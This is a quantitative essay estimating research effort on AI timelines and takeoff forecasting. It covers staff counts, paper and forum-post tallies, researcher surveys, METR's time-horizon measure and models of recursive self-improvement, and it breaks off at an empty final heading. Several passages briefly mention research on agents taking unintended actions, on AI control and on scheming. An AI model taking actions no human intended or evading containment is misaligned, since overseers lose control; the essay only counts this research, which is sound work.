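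AI Impacts has shrunk. In October 2023, a page on its wiki listed four full-time staff, not including Katja Grace. Its site now lists Grace as the only researcher, with two people in support, one of them a freelance contractor. The site also lists 18 past contributors.

Some of those contributors are still in the field, including Kokotajlo and Zach Stein-Perlman, who was one of the four full-time staff in 2023 and is now at Forethought. Davidson, who was advising Epoch in 2022 while at Open Philanthropy, is still listed on Epoch AI's team page alongside its staff, as are Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Brundage, who is a strategy adviser. When Stein-Perlman changed jobs, AI Impacts lost a researcher and Forethought gained one, but the total number of people working on the subject stayed the same. Counting only the organisations that were hiring would therefore overstate the field's growth.

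METR is the largest of these organisations and the hardest to divide by topic. Leaving out leadership and policy staff, its site lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, while another version of the page lists 27 and six. Both totals, 32 and 33, exceed the 31 FTEs in the tables. According to METR, its research has historically focused on what AI agents can do on a computer, up to carrying out AI research on their own. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It also assesses particular companies' models and investigates incidents. Only the capability measurements have much to do with timelines.

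McAleese's tables have no row for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *About FRI* describes work on forecasting in general, with AI progress as one subject alongside bioweapons and nuclear risk. FRI started in December 2022 with a core team of six. If it were still that size and divided its time equally among the three subjects, it would add two FTEs. It has probably hired since, so the true number could be higher.

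The count of the institute's staff leaves out the experts and skilled forecasters on its panels, but they add little to the total. If 300 panellists each spent ten hours a year on questions about AI, they would contribute 3,000 hours, which is less than two people working full time.

The next table lists the organisations together. The last column is a guess at how much of each organisation's research is about timelines and takeoff, based on job titles and how the organisation describes its work.

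| Organisation | FTEs in the 2025 tables | Staff named in 2026 | In research posts | FTEs on timelines and takeoff (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 25 | 22 | 11 | 4–9 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3–5 |
| Forethought | 8 | 13 | 9 | 2–5 |
| AI Impacts | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformative Futures Institute | 4 | 4 (2025 figure) | 4 (2025 figure) | 1–4 |
| METR | 31 | at least 32 | 25 | 4–12 |
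| Forecasting Research Institute | not listed | not counted | not counted | 1–4 |
| Total | 76 | at least 81 | 55 | 16–40 |

If we count everyone on the payroll, the totals have risen only slightly since the 2025 tables, from 45 to 49 for the middle count and from 76 to at least 81 for the wide count. If we count only people in research posts, the middle count is 30 and the wide count is 55. The largest drop comes at the last step, from people in research posts to time spent on the subject, and the evidence for that step is the weakest. For Epoch AI, the low figure of 4 assumes that a third of the research is on topic, and the high figure of 9 includes everyone except the two research engineers. For METR, the range is from about a sixth to about half of the technical staff. These are guesses, and someone who worked at either organization could probably improve them quickly.

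### People at companies, governments and universities

Some of this work happens outside the specialised organisations, at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test how well AI can do AI research. There doesn't appear to be a public figure for how many people run these tests. McAleese doesn't divide these organisations' safety staff by subject. Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff at four companies can't be used to estimate the number either, because a person who measures research automation would look like any other safety engineer on LinkedIn.

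Five people at each of the three companies and five at the institute would make 20 FTEs, half the highest estimate for all the specialised organisations together. We could instead classify their work as safety testing, even if forecasters later use the results, and count only the couple of people who write about the trend. A fair allowance is therefore 2 to 20 FTEs. We probably shouldn't go much higher, because a company with hundreds of engineers using AI to speed up research needs only a few people to measure the effect.

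Economists are the other large unknown. Some study how AI might change growth, and a few ask directly whether automated research would make growth explosive. They work at ordinary economics departments and business schools, and most also teach and study other subjects. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, advises Epoch AI on research, but McAleese's tables have no row for him or his group. If 75 economists each worked on the subject one day a week, they would add 15 FTEs, while ten would add 2. We can't tell from the published counts which is closer, or whether a paper on AI and wages should count at all.

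The remaining contributors are grantmakers' research staff, people at policy institutes, and independent researchers who write long analyses in their own time. If most of them work on timelines and takeoff only occasionally, 1 to 5 FTEs is a reasonable estimate for the group. It could easily be too low, because people who write about AI online often return to timelines, and it is hard to say how much of this hobby writing counts as research.

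### The range and what moves it

Adding these allowances to the 16 to 40 FTEs at specialised organisations gives a total of 21 to 80:

| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised organisations other than METR | 12 | 28 |
| METR | 4 | 12 |
| AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute | 2 | 20 |
| Economists and other academics | 2 | 15 |
| Grantmakers, policy institutes and independent researchers | 1 | 5 |
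| Total | 21 | 80 |

The best single guess is about 40 people. The low and high totals are less likely than they look, because each requires every row to be at the same end of its range. But all the rows depend on the same judgement about what counts as part of the subject, so someone with a strict definition would tend to choose low figures throughout.

The total depends most on how people who measure AI capabilities are counted. METR, the companies and the AI Security Institute together add 6 FTEs to the low total and 32 to the high one, which explains nearly half the gap between the two. Without them, the total is 15 to 48. This choice also had the largest effect on the whole-organisation counts, where adding METR raised the total from 45 to 76 and adding every evaluator raised it to 145. By comparison, whether Epoch AI has 20 or 25 people, or AI Impacts has one researcher or three, makes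 little difference.

One could defend leaving the evaluators out of the count altogether. METR would still need to know how capable a model was if nobody cared about timelines, so the forecasts cost very little extra. That argument seems right when the question is how a funder's money is divided, because cutting every project that aims to predict AI progress would leave most of METR's work in place. But forecasters can draw on the work of more than those 15 to 48 people, since much of their best evidence comes from people whom somebody else pays to do safety testing.

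The estimate of 80 FTEs working on timelines and takeoff includes people whom McAleese's tables miss, so his technical total of 620 is too narrow to compare with it. Todd's vague figure of "thousands" of people working on misalignment is a closer match. If that means 2,000, the ratio of people on misalignment to FTEs on timelines and takeoff is 25 to one, compared with 14 to one using McAleese's tables and the middle count. The true ratio could be higher than 25 to one because 80 is a high estimate, or lower because Todd counted people rather than FTEs, and some of them may work on misalignment only part of the time.

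This evidence gives little support to the idea that half the field is predicting when AGI will arrive. The highest estimate for people working on timelines and takeoff would have to be seven times as large to match McAleese's total for technical safety work, and that total is probably an undercount.

### How much work has gone into the subject so far

Brundage guessed in 2022 that people had spent at least dozens of "smart-person-years" on AI timelines, and possibly hundreds or thousands. A person-year is one person working full time for a year, so his guess covers all the work up to then, unlike an FTE count, which covers the work at one moment.

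The low end is easy to confirm. AI Impacts began in 2014, so three people working there full-time would have put in 24 person-years by 2022. Epoch AI had just started by then, after about a year as a group of volunteers. Adding Open Philanthropy's forecasts, the surveys of machine-learning researchers, and the earlier work at MIRI and in universities would bring the total to at least several dozen person-years.

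Paid research alone could hardly have reached the thousands. A thousand person-years between 2014 and 2022 would mean 125 people working full time throughout, and Todd put the whole of technical safety work at about 100 people even at the end of that period. Brundage was writing about discussion as well as research, however, and he mentioned the countless conversations people had been having about whether the latest AI models should shorten their timelines. Those hours add up. If 2,000 people had spent one hour of a forty-hour week on the subject for five years, that would come to

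$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{40} \times 5 = 250 \text{ person-years.}$$

So a total of hundreds of person-years is believable if we include time spent talking about these topics. By the same calculation, a thousand person-years would take 8,000 people, far more than anyone had counted in AI safety at the time.

Professional work has increased a good deal since Brundage made his guess. If each organisation has always had as many staff as in 2025, as McAleese assumes, the organisations in the middle count had 40 FTEs in 2023 and 45 in both 2024 and 2025, a total of 130 person-years. Perhaps a third to a half of that, or roughly 45 to 65 person-years, went into timelines and takeoff. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what AI Impacts would have put in during its first eight years.

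## Do papers, posts and grants show the same balance?

The balance differs considerably between papers and posts. Strategy and forecasting make up about 0.3% of AI safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences, although organisations that specialise in timelines and takeoff have about 4% of the field's staff. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, timelines and takeoff make up 3% to 6% of posts about AI, which is close to their share of staff. The funding acknowledgements in papers provide some information about grants, but not enough to work out what share of the money goes to these topics.

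### Safety papers at conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) counted AI safety papers to find out how often such research deals with harm to Black people. They sorted all 69,290 usable main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences. Four of these cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three cover AI ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

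A language model sorted the papers in two passes, using only titles and abstracts. In the first pass, it put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva told it to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases. In the second pass, the model rated how central safety was to each paper, and Silva dropped the papers where it was only a minor part, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. The model also gave each paper a main topic from a list of 19.

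*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers three of the same conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) with a similar classifier, and runs into 2026. The two counts show nearly the same growth:

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | Safety papers at three conferences (*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) | 26 (0.7%) |
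| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | not counted | 999 (8.3%) |

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744, while McAleese's count of technical staff roughly doubled. Most of the new papers come from outside the safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

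Very few of these papers are about forecasting. In Silva's count, six of the 2,182 papers are under "Strategy & forecasting", compared with 761 under interpretability. In the three-conference count, eight of 2,328 are under a topic of the same name. Both forecasting shares are about 0.3%, but the second count is only a weak check on the first, because both used DeepSeek models and similar classes, and some of the six papers are probably among the eight.

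When Silva ran a second model on a sample, the two models agreed on the broad group of topics for 85% of the papers, so a few classification errors could double or halve the count of six. But even if the true number were 30, it would be only 1.4% of safety papers. A broader definition of safety would make the share smaller still. Roytburg and Miller's earlier count, which covered some of the same conferences, also included work on robustness and on explaining models. Silva's first pass classified as safety only 27% of the papers they had included.

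### Could a forecasting paper have been counted at all?

A forecasting paper could have passed Silva's filter for safety research, but this was unlikely. Silva defines safety research as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper that estimates when AI will match human abilities does none of these. A paper on how fast the computing power used in training is growing would look even more like general machine learning, and would then be removed before the model assigned topics. The instruction to keep doubtful cases would have kept some of these papers in. Silva's paper also doesn't define its "Strategy & forecasting" topic, so some of the six papers under it may contain no forecast.

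The choice of conferences also matters. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish measurements of what AI can do. AI Impacts and Epoch AI publish much of their work on their own websites, and their forecasters have little reason to spend months getting a report through conference review.

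*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 2,292 papers on technical topics and eight on strategy and forecasting, a ratio of 287 to one. By headcount, there are only 14 technical staff for each person at the timelines and takeoff organisations. Part of the difference comes from academics whom the headcount misses, since only about 600 of the safety papers have a link to a safety organisation or funder. If we compare those 600 with the eight strategy and forecasting papers, assuming that all eight came from inside the field, the ratio falls to about 75 to one. That is still five times the headcount ratio, most likely because of the classifier and where forecasters publish.

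Some technical subjects also have very few conference papers. McAleese lists 100 FTEs under evaluations, about 16% of technical staff, but Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, or 0.5%. Adding the 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations raises this to just under 5%. AI control has two papers in Silva's count and nine in the other count. We wouldn't conclude from these counts that the field had neglected control, so we shouldn't treat the six forecasting papers as a measure of effort either.

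### Earlier bibliographies

Riedel and Deibel (2020) sorted safety papers by hand in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). They tried to list everything that organisations with a safety focus had written for formal review since 2016, and divided the roughly 360 items into technical safety and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance, planning and policy. Their split therefore separates forecasting from technical work, but not from the other meta safety topics.

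The database's coverage was weakest for the kind of work that forecasters produce. Riedel and Deibel excluded blog posts and wikis because the database covered them haphazardly. AI Impacts published mostly on a blog and a wiki, so they included only its featured articles.

Technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and Riedel and Deibel could not explain why. There was no such fall in meta safety papers. Including blog posts would have turned the fall in technical work into a rise, although Riedel and Deibel warned that a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper.

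A commenter, himself a technical researcher, pointed out an error in the other direction. The database included a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors but left out another from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. Collecting papers mainly from safety organisations misses much technical work at universities, which makes meta safety look larger than it is. Riedel and Deibel replied that they had no efficient way to find such papers and would rather drop borderline DeepMind work too than try to include everything similar.

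The newer collections have much the same gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to pick out those that were clearly about safety. The resulting database has nearly 4,000 papers, but its creator warns that it under-represents blog posts and anything without a preprint, so it could easily miss an influential forecast that exists only as a web page. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts but deliberately leaves out strategy and general capability evaluations. It therefore contains almost no forecasting, and using it to measure the balance would understate how much forecasting exists.

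### Posts on LessWrong

LessWrong tags its posts by topic and publishes the number of posts under each tag. In August 2026 it had 20,017 posts about AI, including 552 tagged "AI Timelines", 413 "AI Takeoff", 117 "Recursive Self-Improvement" and 59 "Intelligence explosion". A post can have several tags, so these four cover between 552 posts, if every post under the smaller tags is also tagged "AI Timelines", and 1,141, if none overlap. That is 2.8% to 5.7% of the AI posts. Adding six related tags, such as "Scaling Laws" and "Technological Forecasting", would raise the upper limit to 7.6%.

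These shares could be too low, since some posts about timelines may have only the general AI tag. They could also be too high as a measure of research, because the tag is broad. LessWrong defines *AI Timelines* as covering discussion of how long any major AI milestone will take, including when AI will beat a particular benchmark.

The denominator includes a lot besides safety research, such as news, product reviews and philosophy, so timelines and takeoff look larger when compared directly with technical subjects. Seven of the big technical tags (interpretability, AI control, evaluations, inner alignment, outer alignment, deceptive alignment and agent foundations) add up to 4,280 posts, less than four times the 1,141 under the four timelines and takeoff tags. Both totals count some posts more than once. Adding more technical tags would widen the gap, but it would take a great many more to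 reach the headcount's ratio of 14 to one.

Interpretability allows a clearer comparison because it is a single large category in every count. McAleese counts 122 FTEs in interpretability and 45 at the timelines and takeoff organisations, a ratio of 2.7 to one. On LessWrong, interpretability has 1,493 posts, between 1.3 and 2.7 times as many as timelines and takeoff. In Silva's count of conference papers, the ratio is 127 to one.

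### Why some subjects have more posts than papers

The next table compares papers at the three conferences with posts under the closest LessWrong tag. The categories don't match exactly, but the differences between papers and posts are too large for that to matter much.

| Subject (LessWrong tag, where it differs) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | LessWrong posts | Posts per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
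| Adversarial robustness ("Adversarial Examples") | 298 | 49 | 0.2 |
| Interpretability | 657 | 1,493 | 2.3 |
| Scheming and deception ("Deceptive Alignment") | 34 | 384 | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 345 | 13 |
| Policy and governance ("AI Governance") | 26 | 1,132 | 44 |
| Strategy and forecasting ("AI Timelines") | 8 | 552 | 69 |
| AI control | 9 | 771 | 86 |

Forecasting has 69 posts per paper, and AI control has an even higher ratio. Both fields developed within the AI safety community, whose members often write for each other on forums. Adversarial robustness has a large academic following, and the forum has only 49 posts on it. Forecasting is also speculative, which conference reviewers don't like, and that may be part of the reason for its ratio. But it wouldn't explain the higher ratio for control, because researchers in that area run ordinary experiments on language models.

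Academic career incentives push in the same direction. The creator of the 4,000-paper database thinks most of its papers are not substantive, and that academics wrote the vast majority of them to build a reputation and get good jobs. His judgement is harsh, and he describes himself as new to the field, but the incentive is real and produces papers on subjects that conferences already accept. A forecaster at a non-profit gains little from a conference paper and may reach more of the intended readers with a post.

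Timelines also suit a forum because anyone can argue about when AGI will arrive without computing power or access to a model, and each new model gives people a reason to reopen the question. Many readers also care about the answer for personal reasons, such as deciding whether to finish a degree. So a small amount of research can lead to a lot of writing. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted her draft report on AI timelines, a long study based on biological anchors. LessWrong listed the post as a one-minute read because it only linked to the report, and it drew 56 comments. The report adds one post to the tag count, the same as a short reply published as its own post.

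The count of posts also leaves out comments and conversations, so Hanson could be right that the subject gets too much attention even if its share of posts is modest.

### Grants

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists the funders that safety papers credit. Open Philanthropy is the most often credited philanthropic funder, appearing in 120 papers (about 5% of the total), compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These counts don't measure how much money each funder gave, because a paper may credit a small travel grant or several years of salary. The set also includes only eight strategy and forecasting papers, too few to work out from the acknowledgements how funders divide their money between forecasting and technical work.

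If every person in McAleese's tables cost the same, the timelines and takeoff organisations would get about 4% of the money, the same as their share of staff. Their share of grants would probably be a little higher, because AI companies and governments pay for many of the other people. Leaving out 185 staff at AI companies and government bodies raises their share of staff from 4.1% to 4.9%. Computing costs would lower their share of grants, since experiments on large models cost more than compiling historical data such as ship tonnages. At MATS, for example, each fellow gets about $12,000 for computing.

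Actual grant totals would raise the same problem with METR as the headcount did, because counting all of METR's grants as forecasting might change the result more than counting every grant to AI Impacts. They would also miss the biological anchors work, among the most influential forecasting of its time, because Open Philanthropy's salaried staff did it.

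## What has this research produced for the effort spent?

Timelines and takeoff research has produced better measurements than predictions. The date in its best-known forecast moved 17 years earlier in little more than two years, and nobody can check the forecast yet. But small teams have compiled a record of how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, developed a measure of AI ability that forecasters rely on, and reduced the old argument about an intelligence explosion to a few quantities that AI companies could measure.

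Author lists give a rough idea of the effort. AI Impacts names four primary authors for its study of past jumps, and the paper on its 2023 survey has seven authors. METR's first paper on the time horizon has 25, and the most detailed recent model of AI speeding up its own development has nine. These counts can't be converted into full-time equivalents, because an author may have spent anywhere from two weeks to two years on a project.

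### Surveys of researchers

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace has led the survey of machine-learning researchers four times. Its main timelines figure is the year by which respondents, taken together, give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, lists the result of each round:

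| Survey round | Year with a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years and then came forward quickly. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so respondents may have had good reason to change their minds. The sample also grew from about 700 participants from two venues in AI Impacts' 2022 round to 2,778 from six in the next, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Still, a well-judged forecast should move later about as often as it moves earlier. This one has moved earlier all three times, which could be luck, but two of those moves were large.

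Answers to a second question cast more doubt on the dates. When AI Impacts asked the latest respondents about automating every occupation, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than their date for the first question. The first survey had a similar gap between these two nearly equivalent questions. The change of wording therefore moved the date about three times as far as everything researchers learned between 2016 and 2024. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap, though differences in definition may contribute.

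The newest round was also old by the time it appeared, because respondents had answered in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, of whom 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

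So 2042 is a poor date to plan around, but it shows what published researchers believed at the end of 2024, which we could otherwise only guess. The survey has also reached a large audience. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Many people outside the field know the survey for its question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

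### A standing panel of forecasters

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. FRI defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

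The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. Half of 80% is only 40%. To reach 50% overall, we need the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated. Since the experts put 75% of it before 2065, that year is roughly 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.)

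FRI, too, misworded a result in an earlier report on the panel, giving 23% as the probability of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, according to a correction noted under *Introducing LEAP*. Someone could expect a quarter of the panel to choose the scenario while thinking it had almost no chance of happening. FRI reworded the result after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the problem.

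The panel's short-range forecasts are more useful because events can prove them wrong. FRI asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

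Some of this error came from stale information, since METR had evaluated the model in March. But the forecast also implies a slow pace, because going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is about the average pace since 2019, and METR had already reported in January that the pace since 2024 was much faster.

Longer forecasts from the same panel look worse. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, even a doubling every seven months would get there by about the end of February 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would have to be sharp for their forecast to be right. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) similarly concluded from other benchmarks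 that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

Panellists have changed their forecasts slightly since then. FRI asked 264 of them twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How often technologies have jumped

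In its study of historical jumps, AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of past progress and large if it was worth at least a hundred. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be an obvious break, which the researchers judged by eye. They found the following in 38 trends:

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
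|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

The 14 large and robust jumps come from ten events, because one event can cause a jump in several trends. The Eiffel Tower, for example, caused jumps in two measures of structure height. When Discover magazine covered the project near its start, the researchers had listed only two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Finding and checking the others took about five years of intermittent work.

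The main weakness is how AI Impacts selected trends. It looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Its finding that 32% of trends contain a large, robust jump is therefore closer to an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general. The researchers also examined some trends over only a short period and could have missed jumps outside it, but this opposite error is smaller.

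The negative results are more informative because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed to contain jumps. It found no jump of even ten years' progress in American deaths from syphilis, although people suggest penicillin as an example of sudden progress. The rating of the best chess program didn't jump between 1984 and 2018 either. Across the chosen trends, large and robust jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

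Whether something jumps also depends on what we measure. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in energy per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they brought any jump in energy per dollar. AI Impacts separated simple features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of performance closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day. The 16 trends in features had 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six in performance had two, neither large. This suggests that AI may jump more often on individual benchmarks than in overall usefulness, but six trends are too few to rely on.

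It is surprisingly hard to turn this record into a probability for AI. AI Impacts gives two rates for large, robust jumps: about one per trend every thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points. Suppose we apply them to an AI benchmark that collects 50 new data points over 20 years. The first rate gives a 2% chance of at least one jump. The second gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{50} \approx 51\%.$$

Both rates are misleading. The yearly rate includes centuries in which hardly anybody was trying to improve anything, and the rate per data point comes from trends whose records were much further apart than they are in AI. The study does suggest that large jumps happen but are uncommon, which rules out the most confident views on both sides but settles little else.

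*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the project's main findings in April 2020, and the project's page has had no substantial update since. Only two of the project's 21 case studies are about AI. The researchers warn that many minor errors probably remain, and the only independent check they mention is Nuño Sempere's, which covered ship size and the time taken to sail around the world.

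### METR's time horizon

METR reduces a model's results on many tasks to one number. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

1. They collected software tasks that range from a few seconds of work to many hours.
2. They timed skilled people on the tasks, or estimated the time where they had no usable attempt.
3. They ran each AI model on the tasks and recorded how often it succeeded.
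4. They fitted a curve to the results, with success falling as the human time rises.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon is $h$, because the chance is exactly 50% when $t = h$. Take a model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1. It succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is therefore only 15 minutes. The number says nothing about how long the model itself works, since it may finish an hour's human work in five minutes.

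In METR's table of January 2026, the 50% horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a 90-fold increase in under three years. The 2025 paper had put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised the tasks and the estimates, gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

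| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The length of task AI can handle would have to double roughly five more times from Claude Opus 4.5's level to reach a month of skilled work (about 167 hours). That would take 32 months at the slowest of these rates and 15 months at the fastest. The choice of rate affects the forecast far more than most measurement errors do. In March 2026, METR found a problem in its modelling that had raised recent values by up to 20%, but a 20% cut delays the forecast by only about a month at the fastest rate.

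By May, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for its measure. It put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. METR would need harder tasks, and paying skilled people to spend a week on each one is expensive.

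The shape of the curve is also uncertain, and this affects long tasks most. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model might have a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data, discussed in *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, found that a falling chance of failure may fit about equally well. Given a ten-hour task, a model with a one-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed once in a thousand attempts, while one with the same horizon and the most strongly falling rate in Hamilton's range would succeed about 6% of the time. The time horizon alone can't show this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about a rare but dangerous success.

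Even with these problems, work on the time horizon has probably produced more for the effort spent than any other research in the subject. Forecasters used to argue about whether AI was improving quickly without agreeing on how to measure it. Now FRI can ask 300 people to predict the time horizon and find out within weeks that they were too cautious.

### When would AI progress sustain itself?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In 2013 Yudkowsky instead treated it as a question about returns on investment, asking whether each gain in intelligence would enable a larger one. He drew on evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer chips, but had no way to calculate the answer.

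Forethought's researchers narrowed the question in two 2025 papers. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates feedback through software, better chip designs and building more chips. Software feedback could come first because it doesn't require building factories. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software. Once software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. They argued that the evidence made this acceleration plausible, despite diminishing returns.

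AI doesn't yet do all the research, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the partial automation of today is already enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human researchers or computing power. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

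The first term is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ($g_A$) divided by the growth rate of research effort ($g_R$). Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the term is about 1. The last term is how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get a value of about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

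The middle term is how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. With the other two values filled in, it has to exceed 0.15, or about 15% more research effort per point. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was uncertain, so the gain per point is

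$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency, which adds 4.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 9%, effort rises by 47%, and with a return of 1, efficiency rises by another 47%. The next rounds add 24% and 13%, so the gains shrink toward zero. If each point raised effort by 20% instead, the first doubling would raise efficiency by a further 127%, and each round would be larger than the last.

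The calculation is useful, but its result is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Engineers tend to overrate their own gains, and human labour is only part of research effort, so 9% is probably too high. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would raise the return to research from 1 to 2.1. The next table gives the product of all three terms for both rates. It also includes a twofold gain in productivity, the upper end of what METR found in a survey of technical workers. Progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

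| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

One of the four combinations is above the threshold. It is probably the least likely, because it uses the highest figure for both inputs and ignores the recent rise in AI companies' research effort. But nobody can exclude it with public data. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the nine authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

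An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Suppose that training an AI model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power for that step to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, without improving as quickly at everything else.

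#### The September 2026 paper

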